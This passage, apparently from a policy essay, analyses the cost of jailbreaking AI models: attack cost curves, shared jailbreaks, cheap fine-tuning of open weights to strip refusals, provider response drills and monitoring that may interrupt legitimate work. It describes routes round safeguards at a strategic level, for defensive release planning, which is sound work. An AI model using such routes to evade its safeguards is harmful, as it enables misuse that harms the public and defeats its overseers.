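| True prices are a third as high | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Attackers spend a tenth of their money | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Attackers with equal budgets pool their money | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One buyer shares the jailbreak and nobody fixes it | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Errors in the price change the count by a factor of ten at most, and by that much only because the invented budgets fall into three groups. Real budgets vary more smoothly, so doubling a price would usually have a smaller effect.

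Sharing and pooling can each raise the count at $14,200 from 10 to 1,000. Pooling on that scale is hard, since 142 people with $100 each would have to trust one another with their money. Sharing takes only one person with a working jailbreak and a place to post it, so the assumption about sharing matters most. A cheaper model that can do the same job would have the same effect as a shared jailbreak.

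The provider can limit the damage from sharing. If a share *u* of the other 990 attackers use the jailbreak before the provider fixes it, the total is

10 + 990*u*.

If the fix comes after 5% of them have used the jailbreak, about 60 attackers succeed, and if it comes after half have used it, 505 succeed. With open weights, the developer can do nothing after release to keep *u* from approaching 1. The provider's ability to stop reuse is therefore the most important difference between the regimes, and it matters more than the exact price of the first jailbreak.

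Counting attackers also treats them all as equally dangerous. Suppose an attacker with $100 would do 1 unit of harm, one with $5,000 would do 10, and one with $250,000 would do 1,000. A price of $14,200 then stops 99% of the attackers but prevents only 15% of the harm. That might be excellent for fraud, where most of the harm comes from many small crimes, but poor for biological weapons.

### What to ask before a release

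A developer needs an attack cost curve because a single success rate doesn't show which attackers can afford a successful attack. For the invented population, the developer would test what someone could achieve with $100, $5,000 and $250,000. A single cost estimate can be falsely precise, since the estimated price of the same jailbreak can vary many times over with the method. The developer could report a range and check whether its decision holds at both ends. If a model would be acceptable with a jailbreak cost of $14,200 but not $1,420, and the evidence fits both, the developer doesn't yet know enough to release it.

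Good curves are also expensive to measure. OpenAI may be able to afford months of expert testing that a small company or a university could not. Anthropic wants rules to spare smaller developers unnecessary work. Regulators could first require a cheaper test of what the model can do without its safeguards, and ask for a full curve only if the test shows dangerous capabilities.

The cost of attacking a model at a given access tier is the cost of the cheapest attack that tier allows. If breaking the text interface costs $14,200 but a working fine-tuned copy costs $160, an attacker pays $160. Ordinary settings can also affect the cost. Timm and colleagues mostly tested models at high reasoning levels, which generally make them harder to jailbreak, but an attacker can choose whichever level is easiest. OpenAI's framework sensibly treats enabling fine-tuning or releasing weights as a change that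 can require a new assessment.

Removing every risky permission would hurt researchers. Moving a permission to a trusted tier would hurt them less, but a student without an institution may not get the company's approval. An independent body could decide on applications, so that the company can't turn away its critics.

A developer should also divide the fixed cost of an attack by the number of people who might use it. Nobody knows that number in advance, so the developer should calculate the cost per user both for a jailbreak that stays secret and for one that many people share. Attackers have some reason to keep a jailbreak of a hosted model secret, because the provider will fix it sooner if many people use it. They have no such reason to keep an altered open model secret, because sharing it doesn't make it stop working.

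A provider that relies on responding to attacks should show that it can respond quickly. OpenAI says it has a rapid-response team on duty at all hours and is working with other companies on a common rating for jailbreaks. Ratings would help companies decide which weakness to fix first, but a drill would be better evidence of speed. In such a drill, outside testers could use a new jailbreak from ordinary accounts and count the answers they get before the provider stops them.

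Fast responses also have drawbacks. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI warns that its checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. The drill should therefore include honest customers, and the provider should report how many it interrupted.

Attack costs can fall after release as people find new methods. The developer of a hosted model can keep measuring them and tighten access when they drop. Clymer and colleagues suggest paying for reported jailbreaks and even buying them on black markets when they become cheap enough for a beginner. The price a seller accepts would be useful evidence of attack cost, though buying too readily might encourage people to produce more jailbreaks.

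A developer who publishes weights has to allow for falling attack costs before release. If the cost halves every year, as in the earlier example, an attack that should still cost $14,200 after five years has to cost about $454,000 on the day of release. No known safeguard for open weights makes an attack cost nearly that much. The developer should therefore assume that removing refusals costs nothing, and decide whether to release the model based on what it can do after worst-case fine-tuning.

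An open-weight release might add little risk five years later, because defences may have improved and other models may offer the same help. That is a good reason to reconsider later whether to keep a model closed, as Thinking Machines Lab suggests, but a weaker reason to publish its weights early, because the developer can't undo the release.
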